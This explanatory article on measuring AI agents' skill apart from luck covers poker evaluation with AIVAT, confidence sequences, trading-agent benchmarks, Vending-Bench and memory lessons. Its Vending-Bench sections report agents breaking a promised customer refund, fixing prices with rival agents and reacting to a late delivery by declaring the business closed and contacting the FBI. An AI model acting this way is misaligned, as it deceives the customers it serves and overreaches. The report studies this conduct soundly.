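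The later version of *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to matches between the program DeepStack and professional players. The method cut the standard deviation by 85%, so the same conclusion needed 44 times fewer hands. A few hours of play were enough for statistically significant results against individual professionals. Libratus's developers used simpler corrections and needed nearly three weeks for a result against its four opponents combined.

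### Two models that seemed to beat a superhuman opponent

Provost and colleagues used AIVAT to score language models over 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to an equilibrium strategy (one that no opponent can beat on average). The models played without help from poker software. All results are in big blinds per 100 hands, and the last column is the standard error of the corrected result.

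| Agent | Raw result | Corrected result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| Folds whenever it can | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| Acts at random | −301.7 | −284.9 | 15.1 |

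GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both won chips overall, but their results after correcting for luck are clear losses. For GPT-5.4, averaging over the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held lowers the result from +29.05 to +5.52. Subtracting 9.59 for favourable cards and 13.77 for favourable choices by GTO Wizard AI leaves −17.84.

Even after the correction, the order at the top is uncertain. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 4.3 big blinds apart, with a standard error of 5.3. Grok 4 did not do measurably better than a null agent that folds whenever it can.

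A corrected score also doesn't show which decisions were unsound. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if they shared a suit. Such a mistake loses chips on average, but the model can still win the hand, and the error is visible only in its written reasoning.

### Stopping at the first favourable look

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the evaluator checks the result once, after a number of hands chosen in advance. An evaluator who pays for every hand will want to keep checking and stop as soon as the result looks clear, but each extra check raises the chance of a false result due to luck.

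In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated the effect of checking results after every hand. They took luck-corrected results from real poker hands, shifted them so that the true average was zero, and used them to simulate 2,000 leaderboard entries of up to 5,000 hands each. For each entry, they computed an ordinary confidence interval after every hand from the 30th onwards. In 61% of the entries, the interval excluded zero at some point, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported a difference that didn't exist. Half of these false findings came within the first 59 hands.

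A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, computed as results come in, with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true average. The evaluator can therefore check the results repeatedly and stop at any point. An ordinary interval has a 95% chance of containing the true average only at a single time chosen in advance.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each hand, bets that the agent's true average differs from zero. The gambler can't bet more than they have. If the average is zero, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every hand and reject zero if the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole match. The interval contains every possible average that the same test doesn't reject.

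The researchers tried two kinds of confidence sequence on the 1,227 false claims. At the stopping point, one kind still contained zero in all 1,227 cases and the other in 1,226. This protection makes real differences slower to detect. When an agent was truly ahead by 10 big blinds per 100 hands, the less strict kind found the difference within 5,000 hands in 81% of entries, after a median of about 960 hands.

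### Why the saving is 74-fold or 1.37-fold

AV-AIVAT (anytime-valid AIVAT) combines the luck correction with confidence sequences. Li, Chen and Huang tested it on 71,439 hands that 15 language-model agents had played against GTO Wizard AI. AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54, ranging from 24 to 86 across the agents.

They then counted the hands needed to estimate an agent's average result to within one big blind per hand. Raw results required a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected ones with an asymptotic confidence sequence, but only 1.37 times as many with a stricter sequence.

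The asymptotic sequence sets its width from the spread of the results so far. The number of hands it needs is roughly proportional to the variance, but the sequence also includes an allowance for repeated looks that grows with the length of the match. Raw results take longer and so need a larger allowance, which is how a 54-fold difference in variance can become a 74-fold difference in hands.

The stricter sequence guarantees the stated error rate after any number of hands, so it must allow for rare, large losses that haven't happened yet. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 200 chance on each hand of a corrected result of minus 200 big blinds. Such losses lower its average by one big blind per hand, but there is a 75% chance that none occurs in the first 57 hands. If none does, an interval based only on the observed spread would be too narrow.

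The evaluator therefore has to declare B, the largest possible result of a hand in either direction. Whatever the data look like, the margin of error can't be smaller than:

minimum margin = 4 × B × ln(2/α) / number of hands

Here α is the permitted error rate, 0.05. With B = 200 big blinds, a margin of 1 requires at least 2,951 hands, even if every corrected result is identical. Raw results reach that margin after about 4,000 hands, so the correction can't reduce the number of hands by much.

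Strictly, even the 1.37 lacks the full guarantee, because nobody has proved a limit on corrected results in full-size poker. A player who starts a hand with 200 big blinds can't lose more than that, but the corrected result could exceed 200. In Leduc hold'em, where no one can win or lose more than 13 chips per hand, the proven limit for corrected results is 117.

The 74-fold saving also needs qualification because, when the true average was zero, the asymptotic sequence gave false alarms for 12.4% of corrected series on average, well above the intended 5%. The target precision, one big blind per hand, is coarse too. It equals 100 big blinds per 100 hands, and an interval that wide couldn't separate GPT-5.3 from an agent that always folds. The reduction in variance is more useful for ranking good players because it doesn't depend on this target.

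The minimum margin would matter much less for pass-or-fail benchmarks, because their scores can only be 0 or 1. B is then 0.5, and a margin of 5 percentage points requires at least 148 attempts. An ordinary fixed-size sample already requires 384 attempts for that margin if the agent passes half the time.

### What it costs and how well the models play

Running language models at poker is expensive. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) paid about $0.07 per hand for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and $0.30 for GPT-5.5. At those prices, a match as long as Libratus's would cost $8,400 to $36,000 per agent, and 5,000 hands would cost $350 to $1,500.

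PokerSkill is software that helps a language model play poker. Before each decision, it uses fixed rules to classify the situation, look up advice written by experienced players and narrow the choice to a few reasonable actions. The model then picks one. The table gives AIVAT-corrected results against GTO Wizard AI in big blinds per 100 hands, with standard errors.

| Agent | Without PokerSkill | With PokerSkill |
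|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Rules alone, no language model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

As of May 2026, the best of these agents still lost to GTO Wizard AI, by about as much as a strong professional usually wins. The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and the two together did better than either. Adding the rules improved GPT-5.5's result by 7.5 big blinds, with a standard error of 3.3, which is unlikely to be luck. Adding them improved Claude Opus 4.7's result by 8.3, but the standard error was 7.0, so luck could explain the improvement.

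Without a correction for luck, none of these comparisons would have been informative. At the noise level in the earlier simulations, the standard error after 5,000 hands would be 18 big blinds per 100 hands, more than twice GPT-5.5's improvement.

### Value estimates chosen after the fact

The correction averages zero only if the evaluator chooses the value estimates without seeing the cards they will be applied to. In the 80% example, an analyst who already knows that the player lost could value a win at +1,000 and a loss at −1,000. The average is then +600, the correction is +1,600, and the player's result becomes +1,500. If the analyst had fixed these values beforehand, they would not have changed the player's average result, because the player would have scored −300 after each win, and wins are four times as common as losses.

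Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, did this on a large scale, using 10,000 hands from a contest between professionals and Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. Pluribus lost chips overall, but the original AIVAT analysis showed that it was the stronger player. Kim and Sandholm stress that this analysis was correct.

They adjusted the value estimates so that the corrected results of those same hands would vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win at least 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. When they tuned the estimates for statistical significance instead, they could make the same player appear to be either a winner or a loser, with high significance in both cases.

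Their remedy is to fix the value estimates before seeing the evaluation data. Li, Chen and Huang show that the estimates can instead be updated from earlier hands, as long as they are fixed before the hand they will correct. In a test on Leduc hold'em, estimates updated this way reached a set precision after a median of 2,280 hands, compared with 3,078 for estimates that never changed.

Outsiders also need a way to check that the evaluator followed the rule. Li, Chen and Huang recommend publishing every corrected result up to the stopping point, the stopping rule, and a record of how the value estimates were made. With the results and the rule, anyone can recalculate the interval. Detecting a manipulated correction is harder and requires a separate audit.

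### A score against one opponent

A corrected result estimates how an agent does against the opponents it faced, and the agent may do very differently against others. Provost and colleagues explain this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent that picks at random, a player who always chooses rock breaks even, as does one who mixes the three moves perfectly. But an opponent who notices that the first player always chooses rock will win every time.

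GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it gains from their bad moves but not from their predictability. The language models it faced were probably very predictable. GPT-5.3, for example, re-raised an opening raise only when it held the very best hands. An observant opponent could fold to those re-raises and save money. A corrected score of −16 could become much worse against a player who studies GPT-5.3's habits. Removing more luck would make the score more precise, but it wouldn't reveal this weakness.

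### How other contests handle luck

Public contests between language models vary in how much luck they remove. *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) ran 15 matches of 1,000 hands between six models and compared the models by winnings per 100 hands. If the hands were as noisy as in the earlier simulations, the margin of error for a single match is about 81 big blinds per 100 hands, so a narrow win in one match is weak evidence of skill. GPT-5.2's overall lead is stronger evidence. It won 143 big blinds per 100 hands, and the margin of error over all its matches would be about 36 if it played each of the other five models once.

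The PokerBattle.ai tournament offers weaker evidence. tbreak's *openai o3 wins ai poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 finished first of nine models after 3,799 hands. Each model started with $100,000, or 5,000 big blinds of $20. Losing one full stack would lower the average of a model that played every hand by 132 big blinds per 100 hands, so a single unlucky card could have decided the order.

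Repeating the games is a practical alternative when each one takes little compute. In Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues' *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, language models write poker programs that play each other in a tournament. The programs don't need to call a language model for every decision, so the researchers can average over several trials.

In their *CATTLE TRADE* benchmark, Müller and Müller (2026) take a similar approach to a card game of auctions and bluffing. They ran 242 games, reported an error bar for each agent's rating, and included three simple rule-based programs as controls. One of these programs, which tracks the cards and money it has seen, beat six of the seven language models. The deck's odds are also known, so an evaluator could in principle correct for the order of the cards, as AIVAT does.

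The same arithmetic would work for backgammon. Two dice can land in 36 equally likely ways, so an evaluator could estimate the value of the position after each possible roll and compare the average with the value after the actual roll. Because the odds are known exactly, errors in the estimated values wouldn't bias the result.

Most agent benchmarks have no deck or dice, but an evaluator doesn't need known odds if it can repeat the random event. In τ-bench, for example, an evaluator could ask the simulated customer for 20 alternative replies to the same message, estimate the agent's chance of passing after each, and use the average of those estimates in the correction. The correction would still average zero, because the alternatives and the actual reply come from the same source. Good estimates would require many restarts or a model trained to predict success, and poor ones could leave as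 much noise as before.

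## Simulated markets and businesses: judging returns when the odds are unknown

The luck correction for poker depends on known odds, but nobody knows the odds that the stock market will rise 12% in a year. Most benchmarks for stock-trading agents rank them by return, the percentage by which the account grew. To find out how much of a return came from good choices, an evaluator has to compare it with what other portfolios earned on the same days.

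### How an agent can earn a return without skill

An agent can make money just by holding stocks while they rise. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, presents rta-bench-1, a simulated market in which agents trade 56 large US companies. An investor who put equal amounts into all 56 at the start of 2020 would have gained 40.1% that year, against 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The investor would have needed no judgement to earn that gain, since the list contains today's largest companies, and many of them are that large because their shares did so well.

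A simulation can also show the agent news too early. Many simulations match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 appears next to that day's 16:00 closing price, and the agent can trade at a price set before the news came out. Wang tested a rule that bought a stock for a day after a headline about good results and shorted it after one about bad results. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. When it could trade only at the first opening price after publication, it lost 0.07% per trade.

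In simulations of past years, the model may also have read about those years in training. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked which direction individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It was right 75% of the time, while always giving the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time.

Even without these problems, results from 2022 alone can't show whether an agent that mostly stayed out of stocks that year judged the market well or stays out of stocks every year.

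### Exposure and alpha

Investors use a factor regression to separate the return an agent earned by choosing stocks from the return it earned by holding the market or a popular style of stock. Wang uses four factors:

agent's return − T-bill return = α + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise

T-bills are short-term government debt, which investors treat as nearly risk-free. The market factor is SPY's return minus the T-bill return. Size is the return of small companies minus SPY's, and growth is the return of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, minus SPY's. Momentum is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. The regression estimates the exposures b₁ to b₄ from the daily returns of the agent's account. An exposure of 0.5 to the market means the account tends to gain 0.5% when the market factor is 1% and the other factors are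 zero. Alpha (α) is the return that remains after accounting for these exposures.

Suppose T-bills pay 4% in a year, SPY returns 10%, and an agent returns 13%. The agent seems to have beaten the market by 3 points.

| Part | Factor's return | Agent's exposure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | +6% | 1.0 | +6% |
| Growth | +8% | 0.5 | +4% |
| Alpha | – | – | −1% |
| Total above T-bills | | | +9% |

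Anyone could have earned the first 10 points with index funds. The agent's choice of individual stocks cost it 1 point. (The example adds up yearly figures for simplicity.)

This method gives the agent no credit for its exposures, even if it chose them deliberately. An agent that foresaw a good year for growth stocks would get the same alpha as one that always buys them. But a lean towards growth is roughly one bet per year, and one winning bet is poor evidence of foresight.

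### 91 runs in three markets

Wang ran agents in a rising market (2 January to 11 November 2026), in the falling market of 2022, and in 2020, when SPY lost a third of its value in 23 trading days and then recovered. Each agent started with $100,000 and could hold up to ten stocks. After every fifth trading day, it received prices, technical indicators, its own holdings and up to three recent headlines per stock, all published before the market closed. Its orders went through at the next day's opening price, with trading costs.

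Each period had a named version and a blind one. The blind version replaced companies and dates with codes, rescaled prices to start at 100, and masked names in the headlines. To check for leaks of future information, Wang replaced all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and replayed the model's recorded answers. If anything the agent had seen up to that day changed, there must have been a leak. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but only when the agent made decisions on the chosen day. With the original fixed days, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs.

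The six models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to mid-size commercial ones. They made 48 blind and 43 named runs. The table shows average returns in the blind runs, with annual alpha in brackets, and the returns of three simple strategies.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% (+3.5) | −3.7% (−3.0) | +0.9% (−8.4) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% (−1.6) | −8.4% (−8.9) | +13.7% (−9.2) |
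| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% (−1.2) | −5.3% (−1.0) | +16.9% (−2.3) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% (−3.2) | +1.4% (0.0) | +7.4% (−2.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% (+1.8) | +0.4% (−0.5) | +25.4% (+3.6) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% (−8.7) | −1.6% (+2.7) | +10.6% (+7.7) |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| All 56 stocks equally | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

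All six models lost less than SPY in 2022, but the agents kept only 44% of their money in stocks on average that year, so they would have lost less with almost any choice of stocks. This was not necessarily careful risk management, since they also held back in good years, with 57% in stocks in 2026 and 49% in 2020. Their timing in the 2020 crash was poor. They had 69% in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point, and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery.

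None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant. The run that came closest to significance had an alpha of −20.2% a year. When Wang added up the absolute sizes of the parts of each run's return, exposures made up 78% of the total in the median run. (In the example above, that share would be 10/11, or 91%.) The remaining 22% doesn't measure skill, because alpha was negative in about two thirds of the runs.

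Showing the agents the companies' names didn't help them choose stocks, although GPT-5.6 Luna had clearly memorized information about 2022. Agents that saw the names earned 1.3 points more on average, but they also had higher market exposure in 38 of 43 pairs.

### Two runs of the same agent

Two runs of the same model over the same period with different seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 had average returns 8.7 points apart. Wang concludes that a single run can't rank most of the models. The 8.7-point gap between averages may also be entirely due to chance, because six equally good models with this much noise and the same numbers of runs would still have best and worst averages roughly 9 points apart.

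The seed in this benchmark only sets the codes in the blind version. It doesn't fix the model's random choices, so repeats with the same seed differed just as much, by 5.4 points on average, though small changes to the code may account for part of this. GPT-5.6 Luna traded the same blind 2026 market twice with seed 2, gaining 1.5% in one run and 16.1% in the other. The better run beat SPY by 4 points and had an alpha of 11.1% a year.

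### Comparing each trade with a random one

A run gives only one return, but it can contain hundreds of trades. The stocks that the agents bought beat SPY by an average of 1.01% over the next 20 trading days, a statistically significant lead. That lead alone is weak evidence of skill, because the stocks that the agents sold also went on to beat SPY, by 0.94%. Almost any selection from a list of today's largest companies would have done well.

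Wang therefore compared each trade with a random alternative. If the agent bought a bank's stock, the program replaced it with another financial company on the list and calculated that stock's return over the same five days. It did this for every purchase and sale in a run, repeated the process 1,000 times, and ranked the agent's actual average return among the 1,000 random averages. An agent with no skill at choosing stocks within sectors should rank at the 50th percentile on average.

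The runs averaged the 54th percentile. If the 91 runs were independent, the standard error would be about 3, so 54 is well within the range of chance. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected in each group by chance. In a similar test on whole portfolios, the agents averaged the 48th percentile against random stocks from the same sectors and the 55th against random stocks from any sector. So their choice of sectors may have helped a little, but their choice of companies within them didn't.

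When an agent is compared with a random trader, it matters a great deal that both trade on the same days, in the same sectors and the same number of times. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tested agents on markets where a contract pays $1 if some event happens, such as a team winning a football game. Over four events, an agent built on GPT-4.1 nano lost $110.62 and an agent that traded at random lost $5.13. But the GPT-4.1 nano agent traded 2,077 contracts and the random agent 83, so the GPT-4.1 nano agent lost less per contract (5.3 cents against 6.2). A random baseline that hardly trades is closer to a null agent, which makes no trades and is hard to beat in a market with high fees.

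### How small an edge the tests could detect

A finding of no significant alpha means little if the test would have missed a real one. In rta-bench-1, a single run's alpha had a median standard error of about 7.2% a year, so it had to reach about 14% to count as significant. An agent with a true edge of 5% a year, which would be very valuable to an investor, would pass that test only 11% of the time. To detect such an edge 80% of the time, an evaluator would need about 16 years of trading at the same noise level. Rerunning the agent on the same year wouldn't be a substitute, because reruns average out the agent's random choices but not the luck of that particular year.

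The average over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. With that precision, an average edge of about 3.4% would have been detected 80% of the time. The interval is probably too narrow, because Wang treated the 18 combinations of model and period as independent even though all six models traded in the same three periods. The lack of any significant alpha also suggests that the runs were not independent, since four or five of 91 independent runs without skill should have looked significant by chance.

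The test on individual trades can't detect small edges either. Over 9,101 purchases and sales, the average result against SPY was −0.10% after five days, with an interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. An edge would have had to be about 0.28% per trade for the test to detect it 80% of the time. These results make a large edge unlikely for these six models but don't rule out a modest one. They also come from agents that answered one prompt per decision, without tools, long-term memory or private data.

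### Larger models on Chinese stocks

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) partly answers the objection that the models were too small. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on KTD-FIN, a simulation of 300 large Chinese stocks. The agents traded daily from January 2024 to April 2026. They could look up prices and indicators with six tools but saw no news.

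The researchers hid company names and dates throughout, including in the tools' output. To check the disguise, they asked ten models to identify the stock and the date from the same disguised data. The best model named the right stock among five guesses and came within seven trading days of the date only 1.5% of the time. Visible names did affect behaviour. In a version with no price data, one model traded when it saw real company codes but kept everything in cash when the codes were disguised.

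KTD-FIN measures an agent's exposure from the stocks it held instead of from the movements of its account. Each day, a regression across all the stocks splits each stock's return into a part common to all stocks, a part due to nine styles such as momentum and volatility, and a remainder specific to that company. The agent's selection alpha is the sum of these remainders, weighted by how much of each stock it held. The table shows the five agents that beat the index and the one that did worst.

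| Agent | Median return | Common part | Style | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 |
| Index of 300 stocks | +36.9% | – | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

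(The three parts are averages over several runs and don't add up to the median return. For GPT-5.5 they add up to 36.9%, far below its median of 61.3%.)

Half of the agents beat the index, but that wasn't unusual in this period. Of the 18 conventional forecasting programs that the researchers trained on older data, 14 also beat it. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection alpha above zero, and +0.2 over more than two years is no evidence of skill.

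The result differs somewhat from Wang's. Exposure explains why most of these agents made money, but not why their returns differed so much. The common part varied by 13 points between agents and style by 17, while selection alpha varied by 78. Some models seem to have been much worse at choosing stocks than others. The four with the lowest selection alpha also traded the most, turning over 73 to 101 times the portfolio's value a year, compared with 14 to 44 times for the rest. At the simulator's fees, turning over the portfolio 100 times a year costs roughly 10% of its value. Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error for the alphas, so the order of the better agents is uncertain.

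### An earlier study that found profitable agents

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, October 2025) reached a more optimistic result. It had 13 models trade 20 large US stocks every day from 3 March to 30 June 2025, in three runs each, and compared them with an investor who bought all 20 equally on the first day and held them. That investor gained 0.4%. Eight of the models gained more, up to 2.5%, and all of them had a smaller maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak). *STOCKBENCH* concludes in its results section that the agents can trade profitably, but states in its abstract that most models struggled to beat the same investor.

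The study avoided two of the problems with returns. The trading period was recent enough that the models shouldn't have read about it, and Chen and colleagues repeated the runs. But they didn't measure exposure, the share of each agent's money that was in stocks. The agents started with only cash, while the comparison investor had everything in stocks from the first day. The agents' drawdowns ranged from 11.2% to 14.9%, compared with 15.2% for that investor. An agent with no skill that put 85% of its money into the same 20 stocks would have had a drawdown of about 13%.

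The differences in return are also small for such a short period. If the portfolios were as noisy as in rta-bench-1, luck in stock selection alone would typically move the result by about 4 points over 82 trading days, and the best model led by 2.1 points. The agents also paid no trading costs. Every agent trailed the comparison investor in a falling market and beat it in a rising one, and GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first. Portfolios of stocks that move more than the market would produce this pattern, although other explanations are possible.

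The two studies also seem to disagree about whether agents benefit from news. In StockBench, removing the news lowered Kimi-K2's return from 1.9% to 1.4%, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that news is important. But the return had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs, so the half-point drop could easily be noise. Removing the news changed nothing for GPT-OSS-120B. Wang compared 18 pairs of runs with and without headlines and found a difference of 0.3 points, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7. Giving agents headlines about the wrong company didn't measurably hurt them either. Neither study can rule out a small benefit from news.

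### Live contests

Some researchers have agents trade live, so that future prices can't leak into the test or already be in the model's memory. But each trading day happens only once. Researchers can run ten copies of an agent side by side to measure how much its results vary by chance, but they can't see how it would have done if the market had fallen that month. They also can't test a model released later under the same live conditions.

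In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran such a contest for two months with two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. The best agent on Tesla returned 40.8%, but holding the stock returned 46.9%. The researchers point out that the agent had a higher Sharpe ratio (return relative to how much the account fluctuated), at 6.47 against 6.00. They conclude that the agents showed "genuine reasoning ability".

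Two months of trading is far too little to support this inference. Even with about a year of trading, the 95% interval for a Sharpe ratio in Wang's data was typically 3.9 units wide, and for two months it would be more than twice as wide. The gap between the agent and simply holding Tesla is less noisy because both followed the stock's ups and downs, but a lead of 0.47 is still tiny. The same agent did better than holding BioMarin, a drug company, and worse than holding Bitcoin. The comparison also covers only one period, in which Tesla happened to rise by nearly half.

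### A simulated business

A simulated business can run many times with different customers, deliveries and weather. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built one around a vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which the agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. The agent has to find suppliers, order goods by email, restock the machine and set prices. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula sets each day's sales from the prices, the choice of products, the weekday, the season, the weather and random noise. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold goods at cost.

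Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times.

| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One human, one attempt | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average, but it made money in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. In its worst run, Claude sold nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash made money in one run and failed within days in the other four, so its average of $572 doesn't describe any of its runs well. The human made only one attempt, so we can't tell how consistent human results would be.

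### Whether a collapse is bad luck

Many of the failed runs began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's confirmation email. They sometimes arrived later that day, so the attempt to restock failed. The agent could have waited a few hours and tried again. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the daily $2 fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. In o3-mini's worst run, the same misunderstanding led to a long search for help, after which the agent could no longer call its tools correctly and was unable to do anything for about 1,300 messages.

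The agent was partly unlucky, since it would have found its goods if it had checked in the afternoon. But late deliveries are an ordinary part of running a shop, and the agent's reaction caused the damage. Suppose an agent handles 99% of deliveries correctly but fails the whole run if it mishandles one. Over 50 deliveries, about 39% of its runs will fail. Although chance determines which runs fail, excluding them as unlucky would overstate the agent's probability of success and hide a weakness that a shop owner would care about.

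An evaluator could distinguish bad luck from a weakness in the agent by restarting the run several times from the morning of the delivery, with the same delivery time. If the agent usually waits and carries on, the recorded collapse was rare bad luck. If it usually collapses, it has a weakness that the other runs happened not to trigger. Giving other agents the same late delivery would show whether the situation was unreasonably hard.

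Five runs are too few to measure how often an agent collapses. An agent that collapses in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of completing all five without collapsing. Even if it collapses in none of the five, the true rate could be as high as 45%.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' second version lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the results, this version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The main score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

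Scoring by bank balance corrects a flaw in the original net worth score, which counted unsold stock as wealth. In its best run by net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering goods when it still had plenty in storage. Only one of its runs ended with more than the $500 in cash it started with, and it wasn't the one with the highest net worth.

Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500. An average of $8,000 could come from five balances of $8,000, or from four of $10,000 and one of zero, so the individual balances should appear next to the average.

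*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a June 2026 post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.7, then the record holder, at every setting for how long the model reasons. Its results stayed in roughly the same range across these settings. Consistently lower results at several settings are much harder to attribute to bad luck than one bad run. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, improved a great deal when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning from the maximum to "High".

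Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on the same street for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. This isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.6's earlier $8,000, because a balance in a contest depends on what the rivals do.

### How the money was made

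A bank balance doesn't show whether an agent made its money through good management or dishonesty. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". In a contest with other agents, it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. These are unsound successes, and an agent that never pays refunds will save money in every run.

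Dishonest agents don't always win. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes five contest runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, which it called "technically collusion". Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Vending Times reports a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

These records show that dishonest behaviour occurred, but not how much of each balance came from it. Andon Labs could measure this by changing one rule at a time and comparing the new balances with the old ones. For example, it could pay promised refunds automatically from the agent's account, or stop the competing agents from emailing each other.

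## Experiments in which an agent learns from a lucky outcome

A person who mistakes luck for skill in a benchmark misreads one score, but an agent that makes this mistake about its own run may act on it in later runs. This can happen because many agents save notes on past runs and developers train new models on runs that passed.

### One lesson from one run

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki controlled which outcomes were lucky. Each of the 256 invented situations involves a routine job, such as backing up data, and two tools that cost the same. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the worse one 50 to 70%. One more success or failure could not change which tool has the better record.

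A script then supplies the previous run, in which an agent picks either the better or the worse tool and the run either succeeds or hits a temporary error. Every situation appears in all four combinations of tool and outcome, so the outcome is unrelated to whether the agent picked the better tool.

A language model writes a lesson from this run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published method for giving agents a memory. A fresh session of the same model then sees the log, the previous result and one memory item, which is either the lesson or, as a control, an irrelevant fact about the job. The model names the tool it would use first in the next run. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers across these and several other conditions. The table shows how often they chose the worse tool.

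| Previous run | With the lesson | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool, succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool, failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool, succeeded by luck | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The main contrast measures how much a failure changes the next choice when the model has the lesson, minus how much it does so with the irrelevant note:

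(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6. The same calculation for when the worse tool succeeds by luck gives 0.2 points, with an interval that includes zero.

In one situation, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if the first backup tool fails, an agent should switch to the other. That is sensible mid-run, but the next session applied it to a new run and started with the worse tool. In another situation, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "one failure is expected variance", and its next session kept the better tool.

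### Why a lucky success did so little

A lucky success had almost no effect here, which is reassuring because lucky passes are the main concern with end-state benchmarks. But the models could see a log of hundreds of earlier runs that made the worse tool look bad. An agent that has tried a poor plan once and passed has no such log, and Nakayashiki didn't test agents without one.

The instructions may also explain part of the asymmetry. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to work out why the run failed and suggest recovery procedures, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. It uses different instructions after a success. The scripts also differed, since the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for the worse one.

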